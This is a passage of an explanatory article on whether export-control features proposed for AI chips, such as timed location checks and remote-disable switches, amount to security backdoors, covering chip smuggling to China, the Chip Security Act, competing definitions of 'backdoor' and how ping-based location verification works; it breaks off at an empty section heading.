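# Are Export-Control Features in AI Chips Backdoors?

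## What features are proposed for exported AI chips, and why are they called backdoors?

Export-control features in AI chips would show whether a chip has gone to a place or user that American rules exclude, or stop it from working there. The United States restricts sales of its most advanced AI chips to China, but smugglers have taken many there anyway. Members of Congress have responded with bills that would build part of the enforcement into the chips or the software running on them.

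Critics call such features backdoors. In computer security, the word usually means a deliberate way around the protections that a system's users expect, though specialists dispute the exact definition. Nvidia, the leading American designer of AI chips, has used it to argue against switches that would let outsiders turn off its products. Chinese authorities suspect that Nvidia's chips already contain backdoors, which Nvidia denies. Supporters of the proposals think the word is wrong, especially for features that only report a chip's location.

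### Why Washington controls the chips and then loses sight of them

An AI chip is a processor that does huge numbers of simple calculations at once, which is most of the work of training and running an AI model. Many AI chips descend from the graphics processing units (GPUs) used for video games, and the industry still calls them GPUs. Companies install several chips in each server and fill data centres with these servers. A developer of leading models needs tens of thousands of chips, so a government that controls the supply can hope to limit what its rivals build.

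An export control is a legal limit on sending a product abroad or passing it on once it is there. The US Commerce Department limited exports of advanced chips in October 2022 and tightened the limits a year later, citing military uses among its reasons. The aim is to "restrict Beijing's access to advanced AI", according to *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2025), a notice from the Washington think tank CNAS. The limits have changed several times since. The Trump administration now considers sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to Chinese customers case by case and withholds the newer Blackwell generation.

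The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces these rules. It can refuse a licence before a sale and help punish smugglers afterwards, but it sees little of what happens to a chip in between, because the chip changes hands several times. Other companies build Nvidia's chips into servers, which then go to cloud companies and data centres in many countries. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee on 3 December 2026 that the smuggling happens "somewhere down the road, from our customers' customers' customer", according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026).

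Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, described the usual smuggling route in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. A shell company or distributor legally imports the chips into Malaysia or another third country. Someone then relabels them and ships them to China, and the shell company disappears. The paperwork for the original import can be fully in order. BIS has very few resources to investigate the later shipment to China, and it depends on other governments for help. Fortune (2025) reported that in March 2025 the US government was asking Malaysia to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips that entered the country.

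The records leave much unresolved in the case of Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore. Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs between 2023 and November 2025, according to press reporting collected by the research institute Epoch AI, but Nvidia's own catalogue of the company's sites listed about 86,000. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Huang has said that Nvidia "counted every one" of the chips Megaspeed deployed, and he told the senators that Nvidia had found no proof of smuggling. American and Singaporean authorities are still investigating.

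### How many chips go astray

There are only estimates of how many chips have been smuggled, and the most detailed public one is in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). *Diversion and resale* counts in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100, so a newer and faster chip counts as more than one. Its central estimate is that 660,000 of these units were smuggled into China up to the end of 2025, roughly a third of China's total computing power for AI. The 90 per cent range runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million, and at the top of that range smuggled chips would provide most of China's AI computing power.

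The range is wide because the known cases are uncertain and other smuggling goes unnoticed. Public allegations of diversion, meaning the movement of a controlled chip to a place or user without authorisation, add up to almost 300,000 units. Courts have not ruled on most of these allegations, and some of the chips may never have reached China. In the largest case, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia hardware to a front company, but the indictment explicitly places only $510 million worth of servers in China. Epoch AI assumes that known cases make up between 10 and 80 per cent of the total, and it has no firm way to narrow that estimate.

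As a cross-check, Epoch AI also multiplied the number of black-market sellers in China by the volume each one handles. That gave about 700,000 units, compared with 530,000 from the diversion cases. The agreement is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than it seems because both estimates rely on some of the same press investigations.

Customs data offer a more independent check for smuggling. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The gap of more than $3 billion is consistent with large-scale smuggling through Malaysia, but trade statistics also disagree for innocent reasons.

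The existence of chip smuggling is no longer in dispute. In 2025 Huang said that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", but at the December 2026 hearing he conceded that smugglers were moving computers containing Nvidia chips (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

### A feature that reports and a feature that stops

The disputed proposals are of two kinds. The first, a location check, tests whether a chip is where its owner says it is, without affecting how the chip operates. In the version its advocates discuss most, a server at a known place sends the chip a message and times the reply to calculate the farthest away the chip could be.

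A remote-disable feature, or kill switch, lets someone other than the owner stop a chip or slow it down. It might work through a remote command, or it might require the chip to have a valid operating licence (a signed permission with an expiry date) to run.

Both kinds would probably use mechanisms that modern AI chips already contain. Firmware is the low-level software that starts and manages a chip. A chip normally accepts new firmware only if the manufacturer has signed it by attaching a code that the chip can verify and only the manufacturer can produce. The manufacturer can therefore issue a new version, but the chip's owner cannot freely rewrite the firmware.

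Attestation uses the same kind of signature in the other direction. The chip uses a secret key to sign a statement that proves its identity and what software it is running. A timed location check needs this statement because a smuggler could otherwise leave a cheap computer in Kuala Lumpur to respond in place of a chip in Shenzhen.

Some of the suspicion comes from these existing parts. Researchers at Grunewald's institute suggest that Nvidia could add a location check to its chips through a firmware update, perhaps for less than a million dollars. Supporters take this as evidence that the plan is practical, but a customer in another country may wonder what else an update could add.

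### The dispute since May 2025

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and a bipartisan group led by Representatives Bill Huizenga and Bill Foster introduced a companion bill in the House. The bill called for tracking the location of exported chips without specifying a method. In July, the White House endorsed the general idea in its AI Action Plan, which called on the government to "explore" location verification. That month, industry groups, including the Semiconductor Industry Association, wrote to the House Foreign Affairs Committee to object to "burdensome" requirements and ask for a technical feasibility study first.

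Also in July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to answer questions about the security of its chips. Transformer's reporting suggests that the American bill had fuelled the concern.

In August, Nvidia said in a public reply that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors" (quoted in Export Compliance Daily, 2025). It argued that either would give hackers a way into the chip. The statement did not distinguish between the two terms, and much of the later argument hasn't either. Transformer objected at the time that the bill required neither a kill switch nor a backdoor, and that a timed location check could work without them. According to Transformer, Nvidia's worry was commercial as well as technical, because talk of tracking or backdoors damages overseas customers' trust in the company. These positions are compatible, since a location check might drive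 buyers away even if it opened no way into a chip.

In December 2025 Nvidia released its own location software, now called Fleet Intelligence, which customers can choose to install themselves. Jacobs explained in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that it reports the health and location of their chips but cannot switch a chip off. Jacobs doubted that it would do much against smuggling, because a smuggler can decline to install it.

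The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act 42 to 0 in March 2026. The committee's version gave the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism", up from 180 days in the original bill, and defined the term loosely. The definition quoted in a blog post, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), covers software, firmware, hardware and physical measures, including periodic on-site audits. Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, reads the bill as requiring only one of the listed mechanisms and letting the Commerce Department choose which. If it chose audits, the chips would need no new function.

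Nvidia's software was becoming less optional. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports that by early November 2026, cloud companies in the region had to enrol in it to be official Nvidia partners, a status that brings preferred access to chips. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that on 30 November, Nvidia announced it would require some overseas cloud companies that specialise in AI computing to use the software, so that the Commerce Department could audit which chips they have and where.

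Nvidia says the software now covers more than 100,000 chips. That is a small part of the world's stock, which Epoch AI puts at over 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Nvidia has not disclosed how it will enforce the requirement or what penalties it will impose, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

On 3 December, Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to include the Act in the final version of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill. Maggie Eastland, a reporter who cited people familiar with the talks, wrote that the measure had changed little and that Scott's was the last approval it needed from congressional leaders. She wrote that it would direct the Commerce Department to require a location-tracking or inventory-monitoring mechanism for exported advanced AI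 chips. She does not mention any power to shut chips down.

Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so the Act will probably pass. The Trump administration had still not endorsed it in November, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*. As of 4 December 2026, Congress had not released the final text, and neither chamber had voted on it.

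### What turns on the word

Buyers may refuse a product they believe has a backdoor, regardless of what engineers say. If foreign governments distrust tracked chips, they could move some of their business to Chinese suppliers such as Huawei, although Huawei still trails its American competitors in quality and scale. That would reduce the dependence on American chips that makes U.S. export controls effective.

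Regulators can go further than buyers and bar the product. Section 5949 of the US defence bill for fiscal year 2023 bars federal agencies from buying electronics that contain chips from three Chinese manufacturers, starting in December 2027. In February 2026, regulators proposed a rule to implement the ban. Congress acted partly out of concern that adversaries could plant "hardware backdoors, malicious firmware, and malicious software" during production, according to National Law Review's *Decoupling from Chinese Chips*. A foreign regulator that classed an American export-control feature as a backdoor could cite that law as a precedent.

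Calling an export-control feature a backdoor also implies that the manufacturer should remove it. Nvidia's statement of August 2025 described backdoors as vulnerabilities "that need to be eliminated", and security teams likewise expect a manufacturer to fix any flaw that is found. But if American law requires the feature, the manufacturer is not allowed to remove it.

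## What do security researchers mean by a backdoor?

Security researchers have never settled on one definition of a backdoor. In *Backdoor*, Zdziarski (2016) complained that for decades the computing community had taken a "know it when I see it" approach, and he could find no academic paper that set out to define the term. The several definitions now in use all cover the obvious cases, such as a secret password that opens every router of one model, but they differ on whether to include features that are public, that a law requires, or that only switch a machine off.

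### The official wordings

The shortest definition comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's standards body, whose online glossary defines a *backdoor* as "an undocumented way of gaining access to a computer system". This requires only that a way in exists and is undocumented, regardless of who built it, whether they meant to, or whether it defeats any protection.

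Other American government definitions differ. The National Security Archive's *Cyber Glossary* reproduces an older federal one, a "typically unauthorized hidden software or hardware mechanism used to circumvent security controls". It also includes one from the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which Congress created to review the country's cyber strategy. The commission's 2020 report described a backdoor as "an intentionally designed vulnerability that enables access to a computer system". This definition requires intent but not secrecy, so a publicly announced way for the police to get into a phone would probably be a backdoor under the commission's definition but not under NIST's.

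Internet engineers have a looser definition. Shirey (2007), in *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2*, counts any feature that gives access "by other than the usual procedure" as a backdoor, and says only that it is usually hidden. It can be an unintentional flaw or a mechanism that the system's creator or an intruder installed. It doesn't have to be malicious either. Shirey's example is a manufacturer that ships an operating system with hidden accounts for its own service technicians.

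### Four parts and a comparison

The most exact definition comes from academic work on detecting backdoors. *Backdoors* (Thomas and Francillon, 2018) defines one as "an intentional construct contained within a system that serves to compromise its expected security" by giving access to functions or information otherwise reserved for people with special permission.

They divide every backdoor into four parts, all of which it needs to work. The input source is where the signal comes from, such as a network connection or the system clock. The trigger is the condition the signal must meet. The payload is what the system then does to move from its normal state to the privileged state. The privileged state is the fourth part, and it gives the intruder powers that the ordinary rules would deny them.

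One real example is a D-Link router with a settings page that normally required a login. The input source was the network. The trigger was a particular string that the visitor's browser could send as its name. When the string matched, the router skipped the login (the payload) and treated the visitor as a legitimate user (the privileged state). The string contains "joelbackdoor" spelled backwards, so the backdoor was almost certainly deliberate.

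However, an ordinary login has much the same structure. An administrator types a password over the network, the password matches, and the system grants special powers. To tell the two apart, Thomas and Francillon compare several descriptions of the same system, including the system as its developer conceived it, as it actually exists, and as its user expects it to be. They write each description as a finite-state machine, a list of the conditions a system can be in and the events that move it from one to another. An administrator's login appears in all three. A backdoor appears, at least in part, in the developer's version and in the actual system, but the user does not expect it. An accidental flaw exists only in the actual system.

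An investigator rarely sees the developer's version, so has to infer it. If the program contains an explicit path from trigger to payload, as the D-Link router did, Thomas and Francillon take the intent as proven. All eleven real backdoors in their table are of this kind. A cleverer developer could plant something that looks like a programming mistake. Thomas and Francillon call this a deniable backdoor, because nobody can distinguish it from an accident on technical evidence alone.

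Thomas and Francillon point out that different users expect different things of the same system. By this comparison, one chip could therefore contain a backdoor for one user and not for another. For example, the owner of a data centre may have read the manufacturer's documentation and know exactly what the firmware can do, while a company that rents computing time from that owner has never seen the documentation.

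### Where the definitions split

Whether researchers call something a backdoor can depend on whether it was hidden. In January 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published a fact sheet, *Contec CMS8000 Contains a Backdoor*, about a patient monitor used in American hospitals. The monitor's firmware contained a fixed internet address. According to SecurityWeek, CISA found that the device could download files from that address and run them without verifying them, and that the address belonged to a university with no apparent connection to the product. SecurityWeek also reported that the security company Claroty disagreed with the label. Claroty considered the monitor insecurely designed but saw nothing hidden about it, because the address was in the product's manual.

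Neither side thought the monitor was safe. Claroty has a point under NIST's wording, but whether a feature is documented is often a matter of degree. A manual can print an address without explaining that the device will run whatever it finds there, so a hospital that read the manual might still have been surprised.

The definitions also differ on whether a backdoor must get past a protection. The older federal wording required it to circumvent security controls, and Thomas and Francillon require it to compromise the security that users expect. Zdziarski is stricter and requires a backdoor to be part of a mechanism that enforces a security boundary, such as a login, an encrypted channel or an update service. It must also subvert the purposes disclosed to the owner, run without the owner's consent, and be controllable by someone the owner hasn't been told about. NIST requires none of this,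 so an undocumented service would count as a backdoor even if it asked for the administrator's password.

For a remote-disable feature, the hard question is whether a backdoor must give access. Nearly all the definitions mention access, and someone who can only stop a chip doesn't learn anything about the work it was doing. But security engineers also care about availability, which someone who can stop the chip can take away. Shirey defines availability roughly as a system being usable on demand by authorised users.

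Thomas's doctoral thesis, *Backdoor detection systems for embedded devices* (2018), defines a backdoor broadly, as something that triggers "functionality that serves to subvert its expected security". An unexpected shutdown easily fits that definition. The narrower definition he wrote with Francillon requires a privileged state. A remote stop command probably qualifies, since shutting down a server is normally the administrator's privilege and the command gives it to someone else. An expiring operating licence fits less well. The system clock could be the input source and the expiry date the trigger, but nobody logs in or gains any powers over the chip when it stops.

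Zdziarski comes closest to settling the point. He criticises the Oxford dictionary for limiting backdoors to data, because many of them "surrender control of a system" without exposing any. He also says that ransomware meets his condition about outside control, even when the criminal never connects to the victim's computer, because the victim must enter a key that the criminal supplies. An operating licence would work similarly, because the owner would load a signed permission that someone else issued. The similarity is only in the mechanism, since ransomware arrives without consent, whereas a licence might be in the sales contract.

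### Three ordinary cases

#### A hard-coded password

The standard example of a backdoor is a fixed password that a manufacturer builds into a device so that its technicians can get in when a customer is locked out. Every definition covers it as long as the password is secret. Under NIST's definition it is an undocumented way in, and it resembles the hidden service account in Shirey's. Thomas and Francillon list several cases, including a video recorder from RaySharp that accepted one built-in username and password in place of the owner's. Zdziarski finds that such a password subverts the login's disclosed purpose of admitting only people on the administrator's list, and that an owner who doesn't know about it can't have consented. His remaining condition also holds, because anyone who has learned the password can use it.

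Now suppose the manufacturer prints the password in the manual and the owner cannot change it. The device is more dangerous, since everyone with a copy of the manual can get in. But NIST's definition no longer applies, and Thomas and Francillon's applies only to users who haven't read the manual. Shirey's still might, because it doesn't require a backdoor to be hidden. A feature can therefore be correctly described as "not a backdoor" and still be dangerous.

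#### A factory debug mode left on

Engineers need deep access to a device while they build and test it. They are supposed to close that access before the product ships but sometimes don't. NIST's definition of a backdoor requires only that the access be undocumented, and Shirey's allows for unintentional flaws. *ROSA* (2025), a paper on finding backdoors in software, gives forgotten debug access as an example of an unintentional backdoor.

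Thomas and Francillon's requirement of intent makes debug code left in a product harder to classify, because somebody wrote the code on purpose but perhaps nobody decided to ship it. They note that manufacturers often describe backdoors as leftover debug functions, but that excuse carries little weight under their rule, which treats a backdoor as intentional if the path from trigger to payload is explicit. A Quanta router, for example, opened an administrator's command line to anyone who first sent it the text "HELODBG". The last three letters presumably stand for "debug", but Thomas and Francillon still include the router among their examples of backdoors.

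Zdziarski was less sure about a similar case, an undocumented diagnostic service that ran on Apple's iPhones until 2014 and could bypass the encryption on a user's backups. He concluded that users had not consented to it and that outsiders could reach it, but he left open whether Apple meant to defeat its own encryption or just designed a diagnostic tool badly.

In March 2025, a debug function in a chip caused a public argument over the word "backdoor". The security company Tarlogic announced a backdoor in the ESP32, a Bluetooth chip made by Espressif, after finding 29 undocumented commands, some of which could read and change the chip's memory. Tarlogic then decided that "hidden feature" was the better term, according to Security Affairs (2025), though it still thought the commands could help an attacker. Espressif said they were debug commands for testing, part of a protocol that carries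 messages between Bluetooth layers inside a product. If so, they were undocumented but not much of a backdoor, since an attacker would normally need to be inside the product already to use them.

MITRE, a non-profit organisation that catalogues security flaws, has a category called "hidden functionality" that avoids the quarrel. MITRE's *CWE-912* describes it as any function that is undocumented, outside the specification and not obvious to users, whether or not its purpose is malicious. *CVE-2025-27840* (2025), MITRE's record of the ESP32 commands, places them in this category. In one of MITRE's examples, a device's secure start-up process contains secret access that the designer included for failure analysis. Attackers copy the start-up code, find the secret access and use it to read the device's whole memory, even though the designer had good reasons for including it.

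#### A manufacturer's signed update channel

The last case matters most for AI chips, because their firmware already arrives through such a channel. Few people would call that channel a backdoor. NIST's definition doesn't cover it because it is documented, and Shirey's doesn't because updating is a usual procedure.

A firmware update channel has all four parts of a backdoor as Thomas and Francillon define it. A file arrives over the network or from the owner's disk, the signature passes the check, the chip installs the file, and the manufacturer's code then runs with more control over the chip than the owner has. The channel falls outside their definition only because the owner expects it to be there. However, if a manufacturer added an unannounced function to new firmware to bypass the owner's security, that function could be a backdoor even though it came through a legitimate channel.

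Zdziarski argues that an owner who turns on updates consents only to the purposes that the manufacturer has disclosed, such as fixing bugs. His example of a change that needs fresh disclosure is an update that adds a licensing component the user may object to, which closely resembles an operating licence for a chip. He also considers a government that takes control of an update service by secret court order. The service then becomes a backdoor without any change to its design, because the owner doesn't know who controls it or for what purpose.

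Requiring a signature protects the owner from outsiders, but not from the manufacturer or anyone who can compel the manufacturer to sign. The Contec monitor ran unverified files, so whoever controlled the internet address could control the monitor. If it had accepted only signed files, an attacker would have needed the manufacturer's key or a flaw in the signature check.

### What "hardware" adds

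People in the chip dispute often speak of hardware backdoors, which are harder for an owner to find and remove than software backdoors.

Backdoors are difficult to find even in software. *Towards a Backdoorless Network Architecture Based on Remote Attestation and Backdoor Inspection* (2020) explains that backdoor functions are hard to distinguish from legitimate ones and that every detection method has gaps. Thomas and Francillon assume that the investigator has the program and can read it and watch it run. A chip's buyer has much less information. To check the circuits directly, a laboratory would have to strip the chip layer by layer and compare billions of transistors with a design that the manufacturer keeps confidential. Attestation is of limited help because the chip itself produces the evidence, which a buyer who distrusts the circuits has no reason to trust.

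A manufacturer can remove a backdoor from firmware with an update, but no one can remove one from a chip's circuitry after the chip is made. Firmware can sometimes disable the circuit, if the designers allowed for that.

Signed firmware has features of both hardware and software. The manufacturer can change it remotely on millions of chips, but for the owner, a feature in signed firmware may be almost as permanent as one in the silicon. Saying that a location check "only needs a software update" addresses concerns about cost and redesign, but not whether the owner could remove the check.

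### How the disputants use the word

Nvidia has used two tests for a backdoor. In July 2025, Fortune reported, it told the Chinese regulator that its chips had no backdoors that would give anyone "a remote way to access or control" them. Taken literally, that test is broad enough to cover the update channel. Nvidia used a narrower test in a later blog post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, where it said that "optional software features, controlled by the user, are not hardware backdoors". It contrasted these features with a kill switch wired into the chip, which it called "a permanent flaw beyond user control".

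This contrast combines two distinctions, software versus hardware and optional versus compulsory. A legally required location check in firmware would be software but not optional, so Nvidia's sentence doesn't cover it. *The Chip Security Act*, a fact sheet from the Center for AI Safety Action Fund (CAIS Action), which campaigns for the bill, quotes the same sentence in defence of location checks, starting just after the word "optional".

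CAIS Action defines a backdoor as "hidden, undocumented system access", which is nearly NIST's wording. By that definition, an openly documented location check is not a backdoor. But the group applies the definition inconsistently, because it also calls the 1990s Clipper chip a backdoor even though the public knew about the government access in that chip.

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, a policy group that opposed the 2025 bills, focuses on what an attacker could do. It wrote that chips which need a renewable licence "could effectively create a backdoor that could be exploited by malicious actors". By this standard, a licensing feature that every buyer knew about would still be a backdoor if criminals could hijack it.

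China's regulator did not define "backdoor" when it summoned Nvidia. Its notice, in the English text in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025), refers to "vulnerabilities and backdoors" together and mentions tracking, location and remote shutdown as the technologies of concern. Ten days earlier, China's Ministry of State Security had warned more specifically of backdoors that foreign manufacturers deliberately embed and can use to control a device by sending it particular signals, for instance to switch on a microphone or send data back.

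| Party | What makes something a backdoor | Location check | Remote-disable feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Remote access or control that the user cannot govern | Acceptable as optional software under the user's control | A permanent flaw, in the same class as a backdoor |
| CAIS Action | Access that is hidden and undocumented | Not a backdoor if the software is transparent and the owner controls it | A separate danger, called a kill switch, which the group also opposes |
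| Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law | A built-in mechanism that attackers could exploit | A new vulnerability and a possible entry point for attacks | In effect a backdoor |
| China's cyberspace regulator, in the text from Geopolitechs | No definition given; backdoors and vulnerabilities appear together | A reason to suspect a backdoor | A reason to suspect a backdoor |

Some of these disagreements are only about wording. CAIS Action and Nvidia both reject kill switches, whatever they call them. But CAIS Action and the Center would still disagree even if they defined "backdoor" the same way, because CAIS Action expects that a location check would safely use secure channels that already exist, while the Center expects it to give attackers a new target.

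### Six questions to ask of a feature

It is more useful to break the definitions into individual tests and apply them to each feature separately. The six questions below combine those tests, but no standards body has adopted this set of questions.

1. Is the feature hidden? The documentation should explain what the feature can do, as well as mention that it exists. It also has to reach the people who rely on the chip, who may be the owner's customers.

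2. Does it bypass the owner's protections? A chip that answers a location request through a connection the owner has approved bypasses nothing. One that answers in spite of the owner's firewall does.

3. Can it report, read or stop? Reporting a location, reading a customer's data and halting a data centre are harms of very different sizes, and the word "access" blurs them. An update channel may do none of these today and make any of them possible tomorrow.

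4. Who can trigger it? The answer should include anyone who can give orders to the person at the controls. If only the manufacturer can sign a command, but a government can require the signature, then both of them can trigger the feature.

5. Can the owner see or refuse it? An owner might be able to log every use of a feature and still have no way to turn it off. Zdziarski does not count consent as real if someone has compelled it or the owner can't withdraw it.

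6. Does it open a path for others? Thieves can steal a signing key, and researchers regularly find flaws in code that was supposed to be secure. Zdziarski would call an update service that criminals had taken over "compromised", and would keep "backdoor" for something the manufacturer intended. The owner of the chips would be no better off for the distinction.

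## What does a location check reveal, and does it open a way in?

A ping-based location check can show that a particular chip is within a certain distance of a server. It cannot read the chip's data or stop the chip. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (July 2025) named this kind of check as one of several permitted methods. The security argument is mostly about what manufacturers would have to add to make the check work: code inside the chip, servers to ping it and a record of its responses.

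### Timing a signed reply

The fullest public explanation of the method is *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), where Grunewald works. The check needs a landmark server, a trusted computer at a known place. Suppose there is one in Singapore, and a cloud company says its chips are there too.

1. The server picks a random number that it has never used before, sends it to the chip and starts a clock. This number is the challenge.
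2. The chip signs the number with the secret key stored inside it and sends the signature back.
3. The server stops the clock when the reply arrives and verifies the signature. A valid signature shows that the reply came from this chip and not from some other computer. Because the number is new, the reply can't be an old recording.
4. The server calculates the farthest away that the chip could be.

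The formula for the last step is:

maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

The formula divides by two because the signal travels out and back. (IAPS's version uses the one-way time, so it doesn't divide by two.) Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 km per second, or 200 km per millisecond (ms). If the reply takes 4 ms, the chip is at most 200 × 4 ÷ 2 = 400 km away. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km from Singapore, so a chip in Shenzhen would take at least 26 ms to reply to a signal from Singapore over fibre, however good its connection.

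The 4 ms reply does not prove that the chip is in Singapore, because Kuala Lumpur is only about 300 km away, well inside the circle. An operator can narrow the area by using several landmark servers and finding where their circles overlap, but export enforcers often need to know only that the chip is not in China. IAPS treats this as a separate problem, and an easier one than finding a chip that could be anywhere.

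Checking a chip's location gets harder near borders. Qingdao, on the Chinese coast, is roughly 600 km from Seoul, so a server in Seoul needs a reply from the chip in under 6 ms to rule out Qingdao. Gdansk in Poland is about 100 km from the Russian exclave of Kaliningrad, so the limit there is 1 ms.

### Why a slow reply proves very little

Delay can make a chip look farther away than it is, but no signal can arrive sooner than light could carry it. Internet traffic rarely takes the shortest route. In one example from IAPS, data going from Moscow to New York passed through Stockholm, Munich, Stockholm again and Helsinki, and covered 11,050 km instead of about 7,500. Congestion and the time the chip takes to compute the signature add further delay. Every extra millisecond adds 100 km to the calculated maximum distance.

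A fast reply is strong evidence that the chip is near the server, but a slow one is compatible with almost any location. Suppose an honest owner's chip in Singapore has a poor connection and takes 30 ms to reply to a server across town. The formula gives a maximum distance of 3,000 km, which is far enough to include Shenzhen. The check can't rule out China, but it hasn't shown that the chip is there, so somebody has to look at other evidence.

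The distance limit also depends on the signal speed the verifier assumes. Radio signals travel through air at nearly 300,000 km a second, faster than light in fibre, so a verifier who wants a limit guaranteed by physics should use the higher figure. The 4 ms reply then puts the chip within 600 km instead of 400, and more chips in permitted locations fail the check. After experimenting with real ping times, IAPS concluded that chips close enough to pass might fail this stricter test more than half the time. A verifier can draw tighter circles by measuring how long traffic usually takes in each region, but the result then depends on assumptions about the network as well as on physics.

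The Center for AI Safety Action Fund says the method can place a chip within about 50 miles (80 km). At fibre speed, that requires a reply within 0.8 ms, which is possible only if a server is nearby and the route is nearly direct. IAPS gives a precision of about 10 km to 1,000 km, depending on the algorithm and where the servers are. The 50-mile figure is therefore a reasonable target for a region with enough servers, but too optimistic to expect for every buyer's chips.

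GPS is far more precise than timing, but its signals are weak inside data centres and easy to fake, so nearly everyone who has studied the problem prefers timing.

### What the server learns

The server learns which chip replied, when it replied, from which network address, and the greatest distance the chip could be from the server. If the reply is a full attestation, it may also include the chip's firmware version. The server's operator infers the chip's location from how long the reply took. The chip cannot send its location, as some news reports claim it does, because it has no data on where it is.

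The exchange does not involve the customer's data, the programs running on the chip or the weights of any AI model (the numbers that training produces). CAIS Action compares the check to temperature monitoring, which runs alongside the chip's work without touching it, and that comparison is fair for a single check.

A long record of checks would disclose more, including when an owner installed a group of chips, when they went offline and whether they moved. It would also show how many chips share a site, which IAPS presents as a possible benefit because regulators could use it to spot large clusters and make a "ballpark estimate" of the size of the model being trained there. A cloud company may regard the size and growth of its data centres as a trade secret, and a defence ministry would certainly want to keep such details secret. CAIS Action's line that the Act "verifies where chips are,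 not what they compute" is therefore slightly oversimplified.

CAIS Action also argues that chip companies already gather much more revealing information about their customers, such as the power consumption of each processor. However, most of its examples are data that data-centre operators record about their own chips, which they can do without sharing it with anyone.

Who receives the results depends on who runs the servers. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) would have manufacturers such as Nvidia and AMD run them. BIS would periodically ask exporters or the chips' users to start a check with the nearest server, which would record the result. CAIS Action describes a smaller role for the government. Companies would keep the data and go to the authorities only with credible evidence of diversion or tampering, and no agency would get a live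 feed.

In either arrangement, a foreign owner's data goes to an American company that must obey American law. The Commerce Department's audits, for example, will draw on Fleet Intelligence. Even if "the data stays with companies," there is no guarantee about who could later ask for it.

### Prototypes and costs

Developers have demonstrated a working timed check on Nvidia's H100 chip, using servers rented from Google's cloud, as Transformer reported in 2025. Avellar and Grunewald call this check rudimentary. They add that Nvidia has confirmed it is developing location software on the same principle, with its own servers doing the timing, and that the software will reportedly appear first on Blackwell chips.

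Two sources told Reuters that Alphabet tracks its in-house AI chips across its data centres in a similar way to guard against theft, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*. That would be good evidence that the method works at scale, but only for an owner checking its own chips in its own data centres, where nobody running them has a reason to cheat.

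On top of the cost of the firmware update, Avellar and Grunewald expect the landmark servers to cost between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year. That range matches an estimate reported by Transformer of 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 each. It is hard to reconcile with the summary of IAPS's report, which says the whole system would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. Either cost would be small for a company of Nvidia's size. A September 2026 study by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology found that a ping-based check would be the cheapest way to comply with the bill, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026), which relays reporting by MIT Technology Review.

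### Blind spots

A location check works only when the chip is installed, switched on and connected, so it can't locate chips stored in a warehouse. Avellar and Grunewald note that it also wouldn't detect diversion during shipping at the time. This is a serious gap, because smugglers usually move chips on before anyone installs them. The check can reveal later that chips are missing, for example if chips that should have started replying from Malaysia never do.

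A chip's failure to respond is also ambiguous, since the chip might be in China, in storage or broken. It might also be in an air-gapped facility, which its owner deliberately keeps off the internet. Checking chips there would require inspections or some other method.

A location check also doesn't reveal who is using the chip. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law gives the example of a chip in a Singapore server that could belong to Google's regional cloud or to a Chinese shell company training a model. The chip would pass the check in either case. A customer in China could also rent the chip over the internet without anyone moving it.

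An adversary with enough money and skill might also evade the check deliberately by interfering with the timing, the landmark servers or the chip's key. The security of the whole scheme depends on all three. IAPS concedes that moderately skilled adversaries could manipulate a timed check, although it expects the check to deter most of them from trying. Avellar and Grunewald nonetheless rate its effectiveness as high, which they define as hard to evade even for well-resourced organisations with links to a state. They say this rating is their judgement and is not based on tests, and it looks generous given what the two papers say about evasion.

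A beatable check can still be useful if it is better than the alternatives or costs smugglers more than they can easily pay. Physical inspections, the obvious alternative, can fail badly. In the Supermicro case, prosecutors allege that the defendants showed inspectors dummy servers with the right labels and serial numbers after the real ones had gone to China. Dummy servers could not sign the challenge that a location check sends. Avellar and Grunewald suggest running timed checks continuously as a first line of detection and sending inspectors when something looks wrong. That seems sensible, because failed checks often have innocent causes.

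### Whether Nvidia can build it

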